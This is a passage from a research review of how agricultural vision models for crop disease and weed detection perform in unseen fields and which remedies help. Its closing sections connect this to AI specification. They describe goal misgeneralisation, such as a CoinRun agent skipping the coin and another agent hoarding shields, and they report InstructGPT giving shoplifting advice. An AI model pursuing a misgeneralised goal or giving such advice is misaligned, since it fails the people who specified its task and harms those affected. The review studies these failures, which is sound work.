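*Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 10,335 images. The language models gave no diagnosis for 15 to 45% of the images that a panel had labelled. The panel included GPT-5.4 and some of the other models, so their accuracy scores partly measure agreement with themselves. Developers have since released stronger models, and the scores may understate what the best ones can do.

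Vision-language models may have more trouble naming a disease than detecting it in an image. *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report* (Ranario, Smith and colleagues, 2026) froze the part of Gemma 4 that processes images and trained a single new layer on top of it. This layer reached F1 scores of 68% for diseases and 78% for species, whereas the full model's own answers were right in only 29.7% of cases for diseases and 19.5% for species. Giving the model written lessons drawn from earlier examples raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points and lowered it for species.

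The two measures are not directly comparable, because the new layer had trained on labelled images and chose from a fixed list of labels. Those labels came from 118 collections, so recognising which collection an image came from would have ruled out most labels. The high scores could therefore reflect shortcuts as well as knowledge of plants.

Large models trained only on images have had mixed results. WeedNet did poorly on a new collection until Shen and colleagues fine-tuned it on images from that collection. *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images* (2026) reports better results for DINOv3, a large general-purpose image model. After light fine-tuning, DINOv3 found on average more than 80% of the image tiles containing broad-leaved dock, a common weed, across several drone flights. Convolutional networks needed an extra training step that aligned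 old and new images, and the one network whose errors the study breaks down still raised many false alarms. Detecting a single weed, as in this test, is much easier than choosing among dozens of diseases.

### Whether the models had already seen the test images

The training data of models that learn from the web may include the photographs that researchers use to test them. PlantVillage has been public since 2015 and supplies many of the laboratory images in *AgriPath*. The collections that Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues used are also public, and they do not mention this risk in their discussion of limitations. Closed models are harder to check because outsiders cannot search their training data.

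Such overlap would usually raise scores, so it cannot explain why general-purpose models do badly. Their true accuracy on new photographs from farmers could be even lower.

The risk that a model has already seen its test images matters more for CLIP's good result on potato leaves. Of the 945 test images, 281 came from the internet, and CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Benabbas and colleagues do not discuss whether CLIP had seen any of the 281, or give separate scores for each source. Scoring CLIP without the internet images would be a simple check. A stronger test would use photographs taken after a model's training ended, from farms that have never published any images.

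## Which remedies have worked on farms

Larger models, and models trained on larger image collections, still lose much of their accuracy in fields they weren't trained on. Developers have therefore tried adapting models to individual fields, and some engineers have built machines that hardly need to recognise plants. For a farmer, a remedy works if it controls weeds, catches disease or protects yield in a new field. Trials rarely measure these outcomes fully. The disease studies below report only scores on photographs, and the weeding trials report weed counts but not yield.

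Local retraining needs a different test, because a field is no longer unseen once its images have been used for training. A fair test would use a later season in the same field, or a neighbouring field. Of the remedies already described, only the sensitivity settings in the Arkansas soybean trial were followed for several seasons. The published figures for Nuru's six-leaf rule come from a single trial of 50 plants, and the simulated cowpea images have improved scores only on photographs.

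### Ten labelled photographs of each disease

Nogami and colleagues tried to repair their cucumber, tomato and eggplant models with ten labelled photographs of each disease, and ten of healthy leaves, from the fields where they meant to test. For cucumber this made 110 local images, compared with 97,900 from other fields.

They used the local photographs in three ways. The simplest was to mix them into the training set. Another was to train on the other fields first and then fine-tune only the network's last layer on the local photographs. Their own method compares photographs with one another during training:

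1. The network turns a training photograph into a list of numbers.
2. The program draws one comparison photograph for every label, and the network turns each of these into a list too.
3. The program measures the distance between the training photograph's list and each of the others, and converts the distances into shares that add up to 1.
4. Training adjusts the network to raise the share of the correct label. This pulls photographs of the same disease together and pushes different diseases apart.

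With d1, d2 and so on for the distances to the comparison photographs, the formula for the shares is

share of label k = exp(−dk²) / (exp(−d1²) + exp(−d2²) + ...)

Suppose a leaf with bacterial spot has a squared distance of 1 from the comparison photograph of a healthy leaf, 2 from the one of bacterial spot and 4 from the one of mildew. The labels' shares are then 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%, so the network classifies the leaf as healthy. If training reduces the squared distance to the bacterial spot photograph from 2 to 0.5, that label's share rises to 61%.

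The choice of comparison photographs makes the method local. The cucumber set has 4,362 images of bacterial spot from other fields and ten local ones, so a random draw would pick a local one about once in 440 times. Nogami and colleagues raised this chance to 70%. The network then has to place leaves from elsewhere close to local leaves with the same disease. The table gives F1 scores in the test fields:

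| Crop | No local images | Mixed into training | Last layer fine-tuned | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | 47.7% | 64.9% | 68.4% | 77.2% |
| Tomato | 61.5% | 72.1% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| Eggplant | 75.5% | 81.9% | 84.5% | 85.2% |

The more complicated comparison method added 18.7 points on average, but fine-tuning the last layer added 15.1. Only cucumber did much better with the comparison method than with fine-tuning. The team chose the 70% after trying several values, apparently on the test images, which would slightly inflate the last column.

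The gains were largest for diseases that the original model almost never recognised. For grey mould on cucumber, the F1 score rose from 3.8% to 85.4%. Ten photographs can't cover much of a disease's natural variation, so the network had probably already learned useful features and mainly needed to adjust to the local plants and photography. Tomato mosaic virus remained difficult. Fine-tuning reached 42.4%, compared with 27.1% for the comparison method.

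On a farm, someone would first have to find ten cases of each disease and diagnose them correctly. A disease new to the farm has no local photographs, although this is when a grower most needs a warning. The study also took its local and test images from the same fields and did not test the adapted models in a later season.

### A commercial peach orchard

*Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance models lost to domain shift, and how much they recovered, in a two-hectare commercial orchard in Murcia, Spain. Four of the six labels covered damage that disease models usually ignore: chewing insects, mites, tears from wind or pruning, and stress from drought, sun or poor nutrition. The other two were bacterial spot and healthy.

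Fourteen networks trained on 1,366 leaves cut out of public photographs did worse on average when tested on leaves from an orchard. Their average F1 score fell from 79% to 58%. The comparison is approximate because bacterial spot and mites did not appear in the orchard, so the second score covers only four labels. Twelve of the networks got worse. The network that scored highest on the public images, with 84.9%, scored only 54.8% in the orchard, so a grower could not have chosen the right network from the public-image scores.

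The team then retrained the networks on 143 leaves from the orchard. Retraining only the final layers lowered the average score to about 41%, though the same step had raised it for cucumber. The reason is unclear, but the networks made at most 15 passes through the orchard leaves, which may have been too few. Retraining more of the network usually helped. The average of each network's best result was 78%, almost as high as on the public images.

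Retraining raised the best network's F1 score from 56.2% to 93.0%, but these scores exaggerate the improvement. The accuracy figures imply a test set of only 37 leaves, of which the network classified 30 correctly before retraining and 35 afterwards. A quarter of the F1 score depended on leaves with insect damage, and the test set probably had only one or two of these, since the whole orchard sample had seven.

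Retraining could also have taught the networks to label leaves as healthy by recognising the photographs taken in 2024, without detecting damage. All 73 leaves from those photographs were healthy, and every damaged leaf came from 2025. The 73 leaves came from only 26 photographs, so a random split could have put leaves from the same photograph in both the training and test sets.

Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues advise growers to budget for a small labelled sample from their own site. This is sensible, but a sample can include only the problems present when someone takes the photographs. The orchard was already under pest and disease management late in the season, so the networks learned nothing about local mites or bacterial spot from the 143 leaves.

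### Adapting without local labels

Photographs of a new field are easy to collect, but labelling them takes expert time, so several methods adapt a model using unlabelled local photographs. Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026) tested two of these methods on weed detectors, mainly with drone images, in *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*.

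The first method, alignment, adds a small classifier that predicts which collection an image came from, using the detector's internal numbers. Training adjusts the detector to make this classifier fail. In principle, the detector then stops relying on features peculiar to one field.

Self-distillation uses a second copy of the detector, which changes more slowly than the original. The copy marks weeds in the unlabelled images, and the detector trains on those marks as if they were labels. If the copy is often wrong in the new field, the detector learns the copy's mistakes.

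The team compared both methods with fine-tuning on a few labelled tiles, which are square sections of a drone photograph. The scores are mAP at a required overlap of 50%. CoFly is a small public collection of drone images, and CottonWeedDet12 contains photographs taken at ground level:

| Training → test | No adaptation | Alignment | Self-distillation | 5 labelled tiles | 25 labelled tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
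| Cotton → soybean | 57.8% | 42.8% | 50.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| CoFly → soybean | 4.1% | training failed | 16.7% | 37.2% | 62.9% |
| CottonWeedDet12 → soybean | 6.0% | 6.5% | 9.6% | 40.9% | 65.4% |
| Soybean → cotton | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 9.4% |

Self-distillation raised the score in seven of the nine pairs of collections, often by only a few points. It lowered the score when the model was adapted from cotton to soybean, where the original model was already fairly good. A farmer without labelled images could not tell whether adaptation had improved the model or made it worse.

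In soybean, five labelled tiles did better than either method, and with 25 tiles the cotton model slightly exceeded the 76.8% reached by a detector trained on the full soybean training set. In cotton, 25 tiles made little difference because the task was harder. Even a detector trained on all the cotton images reached only 37.4%.

These comparisons used more labels than the column headings show. During each run, the team saved several versions of the model and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of labelled images from the new field. Even the methods listed as using no labels therefore relied on some, and a farmer with only five labelled tiles would have no separate set for choosing a version.

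Paul tested a simpler method, adaptive batch normalisation, on the three collections of Bangladeshi rice images. Many networks contain layers that rescale each internal number by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. The method replaces the averages and spreads from the training images with those from the new images, which requires no labels. It lowered the F1 score by an average of 11.9 points with one network and 6.0 with a second. With a third, it raised the score by an average of 1.3 points but lowered it in half of the comparisons.

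Label shift can explain why the correction does harm. Suppose an internal number is 2 for healthy leaves and 6 for diseased ones, and half of the training leaves are diseased. The average is 4, so a diseased leaf lies 2 above it. If 90% of the leaves in the new collection are diseased, the average becomes 5.6, and a diseased leaf lies only 0.4 above it. The later layers were trained with diseased leaves at 2 above the average, so the leaf now looks much less diseased. In Paul's tests, the harm tended to increase with the difference in the mix of labels.

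Random changes to the training photographs, such as flips, rotations and shifts in colour, did better. They raised the average F1 score on other collections from 43.6% to 50.6%, with gains in 15 of 18 comparisons. The paper does not make clear whether the baseline already used some of these changes. The method is easy to apply and needs no photographs from the new field, but a score of 50.6% with only two or three possible labels is too low for a grower to rely on. Training on two of the collections and testing on the third did not restore accuracy either.

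### Black-grass at several growth stages

Developers can also try to cover the variation before they deploy a model on farms. Black-grass is a weed of cereal fields, and farmers control it with increasingly complex and expensive herbicide mixtures. Rothamsted Research (2025), a British agricultural institute, describes a project with Bosch, the sprayer maker Chafer and the farm software company Xarvio to detect black-grass from a spray boom.

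The team photographed wheat and barley crops and their weeds from a fixed height, over several seasons and at a range of growth stages. Trained field staff then marked more than 12,000 black-grass plants and 10,000 other weeds in almost 5,000 images. This is close to the remedy that follows from the coverage view.

The machine carries 28 cameras at a height of 1.1 metres. It sprays areas where the software detects black-grass instead of aiming at single plants, so it can still spray seedlings the software misses if the software detects others nearby.

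The Rothamsted team checked the results by repeatedly mapping black-grass on more than 100 hectares over three years. A whole-farm test over several seasons could show whether detection stays accurate when the weather and the weeds change. But the announcement includes no detection rate, herbicide saving or count of surviving weeds. A Bosch engineer reports "good accuracy", but Bosch is a partner in the project. The announcement also leaves out whether the team tested the software in fields or seasons that had supplied no training images.

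### A new model for each sugarcane field

Researchers at James Cook University in Australia trained new models on local images because an existing model might not transfer. *Precision robotic spot-spraying* (Rahimi Azghadi, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) reports six trials of their sprayer, AutoWeed, in Queensland in 2021 and 2022. The researchers first drove a vehicle with cameras through the crop for about an hour, labelled some of the images, and trained a small network on them. They then alternated between strips spot-sprayed by AutoWeed and strips sprayed all over with herbicide.

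Drone photographs taken 6 to 14 days later showed how many of the target weeds had visible herbicide damage. A drone problem prevented this count in the first trial. The other five gave these results:

| Trial | Target weeds | Herbicide used, compared with blanket spraying | Weeds damaged, blanket spraying | Weeds damaged, AutoWeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nutgrass | 41% | 97% | 95% |
| 3 | Nutgrass | 92% | 97% | 89% |
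| 4 | Grasses | 47% | 99% | 96% |
| 5 | Broadleaf weeds | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | Nutgrass | 35% | 100% | 96% |

Trials 4 and 5 took place in mung beans, which farmers grow in rotation with sugarcane. Across all six trials, AutoWeed used 35% less herbicide on average. In the five trials with weed counts, it damaged 95% of the weeds, compared with 99% for blanket spraying.

In trial 6, AutoWeed damaged 96% of the weeds, while spraying the same share of the ground at random would have damaged about 35%. In trial 3, both figures were about 89%, so that trial gives no evidence that the software helped. Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues found that the sprayer's shadow had left many of the trial 3 images too dark. The trial 3 model also had the fewest labelled images, 8,638 compared with more than 55,000 for each of the other models.

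Labelling was the main extra work. Annotators processed about 2,000 image tiles an hour, so labelling took 4.5 hours for trial 3 and 45 hours for trial 6. They marked only whether a tile contained a target weed, which is faster than drawing a box around every plant. Training took four to five hours on one graphics card. The paper does not compare the cost of this work with the value of the herbicide saved.

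In the trials, the first irrigation runoff also carried 54% less herbicide per hectare, on average, than after blanket spraying. This matters because the region drains towards the Great Barrier Reef. The research was funded with reef conservation money.

Visible damage does not prove that a weed died. In two of the nutgrass trials, the only symptom at the time of the count was slight yellowing, and some of those plants may have recovered. The team did not measure yield or revisit the fields in a later season. Three of the eight authors work for or own shares in the company that makes AutoWeed.

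Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues warn that their models may be useless in other sugarcane regions and recommend training on local images for each new combination of weed and crop. They have good evidence that local training can work within weeks of collecting the images. Whether a farmer must repeat the labelling every year remains untested.

### Weeding by position

The FarmDroid FD20, a commercial field robot, can weed crops such as beet with almost no need to tell crop from weed by appearance. It sows the crop itself, records where it placed the seeds, and later hoes the ground around those positions.

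Palva, Kaila and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the Performance of a Field Weeding Location-Based Robot Using YOLOv8*, tested the robot in a two-hectare sugar beet field in Finland in 2023. They used image recognition only to count plants afterwards. By 5 July, when the robot had weeded six times, the three parts of the field looked like this:

| | Robot | Herbicide | Untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
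| Weeds per square metre | 4.3 | 1.4 | 12.0 |
| Ground covered by weeds | 15.2% | 3.5% | 69.3% |
| Beets per square metre | 5.0 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Ground covered by beets | 11.4% | 17.3% | 4.4% |

The robot left about a third as many weeds as the untreated area had, but three times as many as herbicide did. Most of the surviving weeds stood next to the beets, where they compete most with the crop. To protect the crop, the team had set the hoe to stay 4 centimetres away from each beet on one side and 5 on the other. The robot sowed the beets 18 centimetres apart, so the hoe could not reach at least half of each row.

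Between 27 June and 5 July, the number of weeds in the robot's area stayed the same, but their ground cover rose from 5.5% to 15.2%. The weeds beside the beets spread once the competition between the rows was gone. The safety margin works much like a decision threshold, since narrowing it would remove more weeds and probably destroy more beets. A camera could let the hoe cut closer, but the robot would then again depend on recognising plants.

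The robot is also slow. At its top speed of 0.7 kilometres an hour, covering six rows half a metre apart, it needs at least nine and a half hours for one pass over two hectares. The trial covered one field in one year, and the team did not measure yield. The weed counts are approximate, because the counting software had an F1 score of 82.4% for weeds. In the untreated area, where the weeds had grown together, the team had to estimate their positions by hand.

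### Commercial machines and outside tests

Future Farming's *Test* (2022) reports that two prototype weeding robots removed a modest 55.7% of weeds on average when a researcher from Wageningen University tested them in carrots and onions. Both robots were at an early stage of development, so the result is weak evidence of how well the machines on sale in 2026 work.

Manufacturers usually advertise savings. On its product page *Sugar beet*, the Swiss company Ecorobotix promises that its Ara sprayer uses up to 95% less herbicide and says that the machine adapts to beets that emerge at different times. "Up to" makes the 95% a best case. In the sugarcane trials, the saving ranged from 8% to 65%, mainly because some fields had many more weeds than others.

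The company's sprayer uses a separate recognition algorithm for each crop, according to Agraaf's *Spotsprayer tegen ziekten en plagen in vollegrondsgroente*, a Dutch trade report. The Dutch research company Vertify tested the machine for one day on young lettuce and pointed cabbage, using it against diseases and pests. The software only had to find the crop plants and estimate their size, not recognise diseases, because the machine treats every crop plant. It saves product by leaving the bare soil unsprayed. This saving should shrink as the plants grow and cover more of the soil.

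To share the cost of collecting images, several robot makers are pooling photographs of five crops with vegetable processors and a growers' organisation. BOM, a development agency in the Dutch province of Brabant, describes the project in *Stronger together against weeds* and gives the amount of training data needed as one reason robots have been slow to reach the market. The robots collect the images on a test field, but the Japanese leaf studies suggest that adding fields would help more than taking more photographs in the same one.

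### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A model could also refer doubtful images to a person, but this is difficult on a moving sprayer. In the sugarcane trials, AutoWeed opened a nozzle about 58 milliseconds after taking a picture, while an annotator needed about 1.8 seconds per tile. A sprayer moving at 8 kilometres an hour travels 4 metres in that time. A person would therefore have to review the doubtful images before the spraying pass, perhaps after a drone flight. A grower using a disease app can more easily wait for an expert's answer.

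Referral also works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. In the invented example of leaves on dark and pale paper, the model misclassified half of the leaves in the field. If it referred every leaf on which its confidence was below 90%, it would refer 50 out of every 100 field leaves, including 40 of its 50 errors, and correctly classify 40 of the other 50. On the training images it would refer only 23 out of 100, so the higher referral rate in the field would also warn the user that something had changed.

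The same rule would not catch the wild mustard seedling that the two-measurement model classified as canola with 99.97% confidence. Catching such errors would require checking a random sample of confident classifications as well.

### Effects, costs and duration

The scores below use different measures, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Trial | Measured effect | Cost | How long the benefit lasted |
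|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labelled local images per label | Nogami and colleagues, three vegetable crops | F1 up 9.7 to 29.5 points with the comparison method | 70 to 120 labelled images per crop | No test in a later season |
| Fine-tuning on local leaves | Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues, peach | Average F1 from 58% to 78%, using the best result for each network | 143 labelled leaves | No test in a later season |
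| Self-distillation | Prabhakar and colleagues, weeds | mAP down 8.0 to up 18.1 points | Unlabelled images, plus labelled ones to choose a version | Not tested |
| 25 labelled tiles | Prabhakar and colleagues, weeds | mAP up 22.2 points from cotton to soybean, 1.9 from soybean to cotton | 25 labelled tiles, plus labelled ones to choose a version | Not tested |
| Adaptive batch normalisation | Paul, rice | F1 down 11.9 to up 1.3 points, depending on the network | Unlabelled images | Not tested |
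| Random changes to training images | Paul, rice | F1 up 7.0 points | No new images | Not tested |
| Images from several growth stages | Rothamsted Research, black-grass | No figure in the announcement | Almost 5,000 annotated images | Three years of mapping, without published figures in the announcement |
| A model trained on each site's images | Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues, sugarcane and mung beans | 35% less herbicide; 95% of weeds damaged, compared with 99% | 4.5 to 45 hours of labelling per model | Checked 6 to 14 days after spraying |
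| Weeding by position | Palva and colleagues, sugar beet | 4.3 weeds per square metre, compared with 1.4 after herbicide and 12.0 untreated | Six passes by 5 July, each at least 9.5 hours for two hectares | Weed cover almost tripled in eight days |

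## What the trials show about specifying categories for an AI that acts

A cucumber model that had almost always missed grey mould learned to recognise it from a few local photographs. Its original training images had not determined where the category's boundary should be. The same problem can arise wherever people define a category by examples. Many boundaries fit any finite set of examples, and a test on similar examples cannot distinguish between them because they all classify those examples correctly. The differences appear only in new conditions, when a machine may already be acting on its classifications.

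### Many boundaries fit the same examples

In the canola and wild mustard example, adult canola scored 1 for hairs and 1 for colour, and adult mustard scored 8 and 6. Labelling a plant as mustard if it scores above 4 for hairs separates the two perfectly, and so does labelling it as mustard if it scores above 3 for colour. The two rules give different results for a mustard plant with hairy stems but pale leaf joints, which might score 7 and 2. Both rules fit the adult plants equally well, so incidental details of the training decide which one the model follows.

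D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in their paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score alike on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. The team trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets randomly chosen details such as the starting parameters.

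| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet, familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, the closest of these tests to an unseen field, the copies varied by only 0.2 points. All of them did badly, so the random seed explains little of the overall loss on ObjectNet, but it had more effect on individual answers. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object, though models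 that are usually wrong have many ways to disagree.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between training and use. The invented example of leaves on dark and pale paper shows a conflict, because using the background raised the training score and every copy of the model would probably learn that shortcut. The two mustard rules show underspecification, because they score equally well and the choice between them is arbitrary. Training several copies helps to tell the two problems apart. With underspecification, developers can add a requirement without lowering the ordinary test score, but with a conflict they should expect that score to fall.

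Later work has found the same effect in fine-tuned models. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of cities, again changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining cities. In every fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model scored 89% on new questions of this kind, but scores on questions that mixed the two groups ranged from 7% to 50%.

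The models had looked almost equally good before fine-tuning. Of the 27 with the lowest training error, only two were among the 15 that later did best on mixed questions. Yang and Park did not test image models, so their result only suggests what might happen to a plant model after local retraining.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports adapting one image model to blurred photographs without labels, using a method that makes the model's answers more confident. Five runs with different seeds ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the most confident run reached only 34.6%. A farmer who adapted a model with unlabelled photographs could not use its confidence to choose the most accurate version.

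Passing one difficult test may not predict success on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven unfamiliar collections of sentence pairs. One model scored 86.0% on one collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing scores 50%. After controlling for ordinary test scores, the study found that success on one collection sometimes went with success on another and sometimes with failure. If models that classify plants behave similarly, one that does well in a new field may still do poorly in a new year.

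A useful test must include cases on which the candidate models make different predictions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formally describes the smallest test that can decide between two models that fit the same data. One hairy plant with pale leaf joints is enough to decide between the two mustard rules, while another thousand typical adults would not help because both rules classify them the same way.

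### Goal misgeneralisation

The examples used to train a system to act can also leave its goal ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the developer gives the system an imperfect substitute for the intended goal, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the second problem by behaviour. In new conditions, the system keeps the abilities the intended task requires but behaves as though it were pursuing a different goal that also earned good scores in training. The system need not represent that goal explicitly.

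The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a program learns by trial and reward to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the program often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran to the end without collecting the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that modest variety in the coin's position during training prevented the failure. Programs trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

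Training in another of their games resembles training on only part of a growing season. A program earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could collect shields for protection. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Programs trained on 100-step games did not have this problem, because their training included the later stage.

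Shah and colleagues also count image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, such as a wolf detector that responds to snow, as cases of goal misgeneralisation. The farm results fit their definition only partly. The cucumber network may have had the necessary ability, since a few local photographs improved it so much. But the definition also requires that the model do some other task well, such as recognising the photo session, and Noyan's test did not measure how well leaf models do that. A cassava model that misses most mildly diseased leaflets may just be failing at its task. Most of the trials are therefore stronger evidence of ordinary misgeneralisation than of misdirected goals.

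*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general result that training may produce the wrong goal whenever nothing in the training environment distinguishes it from the right one. The result does not show how often this happens.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to cases where informative examples exist but are rare. Suppose a simulated mouse is meant to find cheese, which lies in the corner in 99 out of 100 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns at least 99% of the possible reward. Training that stops within 1% of the best possible score may never correct this behavior.

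The team's remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a situation and the reward the program earns:

regret = best possible reward − reward earned

Training is designed to minimise regret in the worst situation rather than maximise the average reward. For the corner-seeking mouse, the worst mazes are those with the cheese outside the corner, so training concentrates on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this prevents goal misgeneralisation if the training comes close enough to its optimum. In their experiments, current methods reduced the problem but did not always eliminate it. The proof also assumes that developers can include rare situations in training and score them correctly, which is difficult for situations nobody has anticipated, such as copper-coated leaves.

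### Concept extrapolation

*Concept Extrapolation*, by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, addresses cases that the training examples leave open. It describes the skill of taking a concept from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of a hot dog detector that is given a new combination of sausage and bread.

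Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that almost every concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features that can separate. They use the definition of death as an example. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went together with permanent unconsciousness and the decay of the brain. Heart surgery separated these signs, so the definition had to change.

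Two cases from the farm trials show that extending a category can require different kinds of knowledge. An apple leaf with scab still has scab when a copper coating makes it shine, so classifying it requires only better knowledge of how coatings change a leaf's appearance. Classifying corn left over from a failed first sowing would instead require knowledge of the farmer's purpose.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, report that their program ACE solved the CoinRun problem by correctly extending an incompletely defined goal. This shows that the failure can be avoided in a simple game. But the researchers already knew they wanted the coin, so the game does not test what a system should do when people have not yet decided how a category applies. Franklin and colleagues also recommend retraining during use and regular tests on varied data, much as the farm trials suggest.

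### Examples, purposes and outcomes

A developer can specify a category by examples, by a definition based on cause or purpose, or by the results of acting. In a soybean field, the three approaches can lead to different decisions:

| Plant | Photographs of mature pigweeds and soybeans | "Any plant the farmer did not sow" | "Spray if it costs less than leaving the plant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigweed with two leaves | Unsettled | Weed | Spray |
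| Pigweed 20 cm tall | Weed | Weed | Use another method if the herbicide no longer works |
| Corn from last year's seed | Unsettled | Weed | Spray if the herbicide kills corn |
| Soybean in its row | Crop | Crop | Leave |

Examples can convey differences that people recognise but struggle to describe, and most developers already have them. But they don't establish how to classify anything that looks different from the collection, and they often don't show what the categories are for. According to *iNatAg* (2025), most plant collections label species without recording whether the plant is a crop or a weed.

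A definition settles many of these cases in advance, including corn that sprouts from last year's crop. For a disease, a laboratory test can settle cases that experts cannot identify by eye. But the definition gives the camera no new information, and someone still has to tell the sprayer what the farmer planted.

Specifying the outcome connects the category to what people care about, and can correct a definition that calls for useless spraying. But it is hard to choose which outcomes to count and for how long. A system that counted only yield and spraying cost would have chosen the lowest sensitivity in the Arkansas trial, although that setting left the most weeds. This would be goal misspecification, because the measure leaves out weeds in later years.

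The approaches work best together. Developers can use a definition to specify which plants belong in a category, examples to train a model to recognise them, and outcomes to check whether acting on the model's answers helps.

### A specification for spraying pigweed

Suppose a farmer wants to spray Palmer amaranth and waterhemp with glufosinate in soybeans that tolerate it. The numbers in this specification are illustrative, but most of them follow from the trials:

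| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Unit judged | One square metre of ground, which counts as positive if it contains a living pigweed |
| Growth stages | Seed leaves only; true leaves and up to 2.5 cm tall; 2.5 to 8 cm tall |
| Ground truth | People mark plants before spraying and check them afterwards |
| Cost of an error | 1 cent for spraying a clean square metre, 10 cents for missing a pigweed |
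| Cases for a person | Pigweeds over 8 cm, fields with unusual disagreement, and a random sample of confident decisions |
| Test | Ten fields and one year that supplied no training images |

The herbicide determines how finely the system must distinguish plants. Glufosinate can kill any small pigweed, so the system need not tell Palmer amaranth from redroot pigweed. If the farmer used glyphosate, which waterhemp can resist, the species would matter. Average accuracy over many species helps little in choosing a model, because errors can concentrate in a few species. The weed model of Shen and colleagues made no errors on 41% of its species, but did badly on a separate set of pigweeds and their relatives.

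Each growth stage needs its own score. If 1% of the marked plants have only their seed leaves, a model can miss all of them and still find 99% of the plants. Since people often cannot identify such young plants either, they could mark some in an unsprayed strip and identify them when the true leaves appear. Counts at harvest and the next spring would show whether the sprayed plants died and how many the machine had missed.

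At these costs, the spraying threshold is about 9%. The 10-cent figure is the least certain because it depends on seeds that may germinate years later.

Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that fit the training data and referring cases to people when the models disagree. They warn that requiring unanimous agreement may make a system too cautious, and a calculation for a ten-hectare field shows why. Suppose five models each give a wrong answer on 3% of the patches, independently of one another. At least one model will then be wrong on this share of the patches:

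1 − 0.97^5 = 14%

A person working at the pace of the annotators in the sugarcane trials would need seven hours to review about 14,000 of the field's 100,000 square metres. Spraying all 14,000 would cost about $140, so the farmer might as well spray them without a review.

It would be more useful for a person to check fields where the models disagree much more than usual, since this can mean that conditions have changed. Disagreement will not reveal a shortcut that all five models share, so the specification also includes a random sample of confident decisions.

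For the test, the farmer could require the machine to hit at least 90% of the marked pigweeds at each stage in every field, while leaving most weed-free ground unsprayed. Judging the machine by its worst field follows the same reasoning as minimising the worst regret. With 100 plants per stage in each field, each hit rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Three stages in ten fields would require 3,000 marked plants, less than half the number Avent and colleagues analysed in their five-state study.

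Ten successes still leave considerable doubt. A machine that would fail in 26% of all fields has about a 5% chance of passing in ten fields chosen at random. With 30 fields, a machine that would fail in about 10% of all fields has the same chance of passing. The test should also include familiar fields in the new year and new fields in a familiar year, to help determine whether the change of field or year caused a failure.

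### How far the comparison extends

Farms differ from many other settings where AI systems act. People can often check a sprayer's errors within days and count the surviving weeds before harvest. Plants do not change their appearance within a day to evade a camera, as a person might reword a message to evade a filter. Farmers also largely agree that a pigweed in a soybean field is a weed.

People agree much less about categories such as harmful advice. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but Shah and colleagues report that it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. This might be goal misgeneralisation, if its training included few harmful requests. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. The failure is hard even to diagnose without agreement on the intended category.

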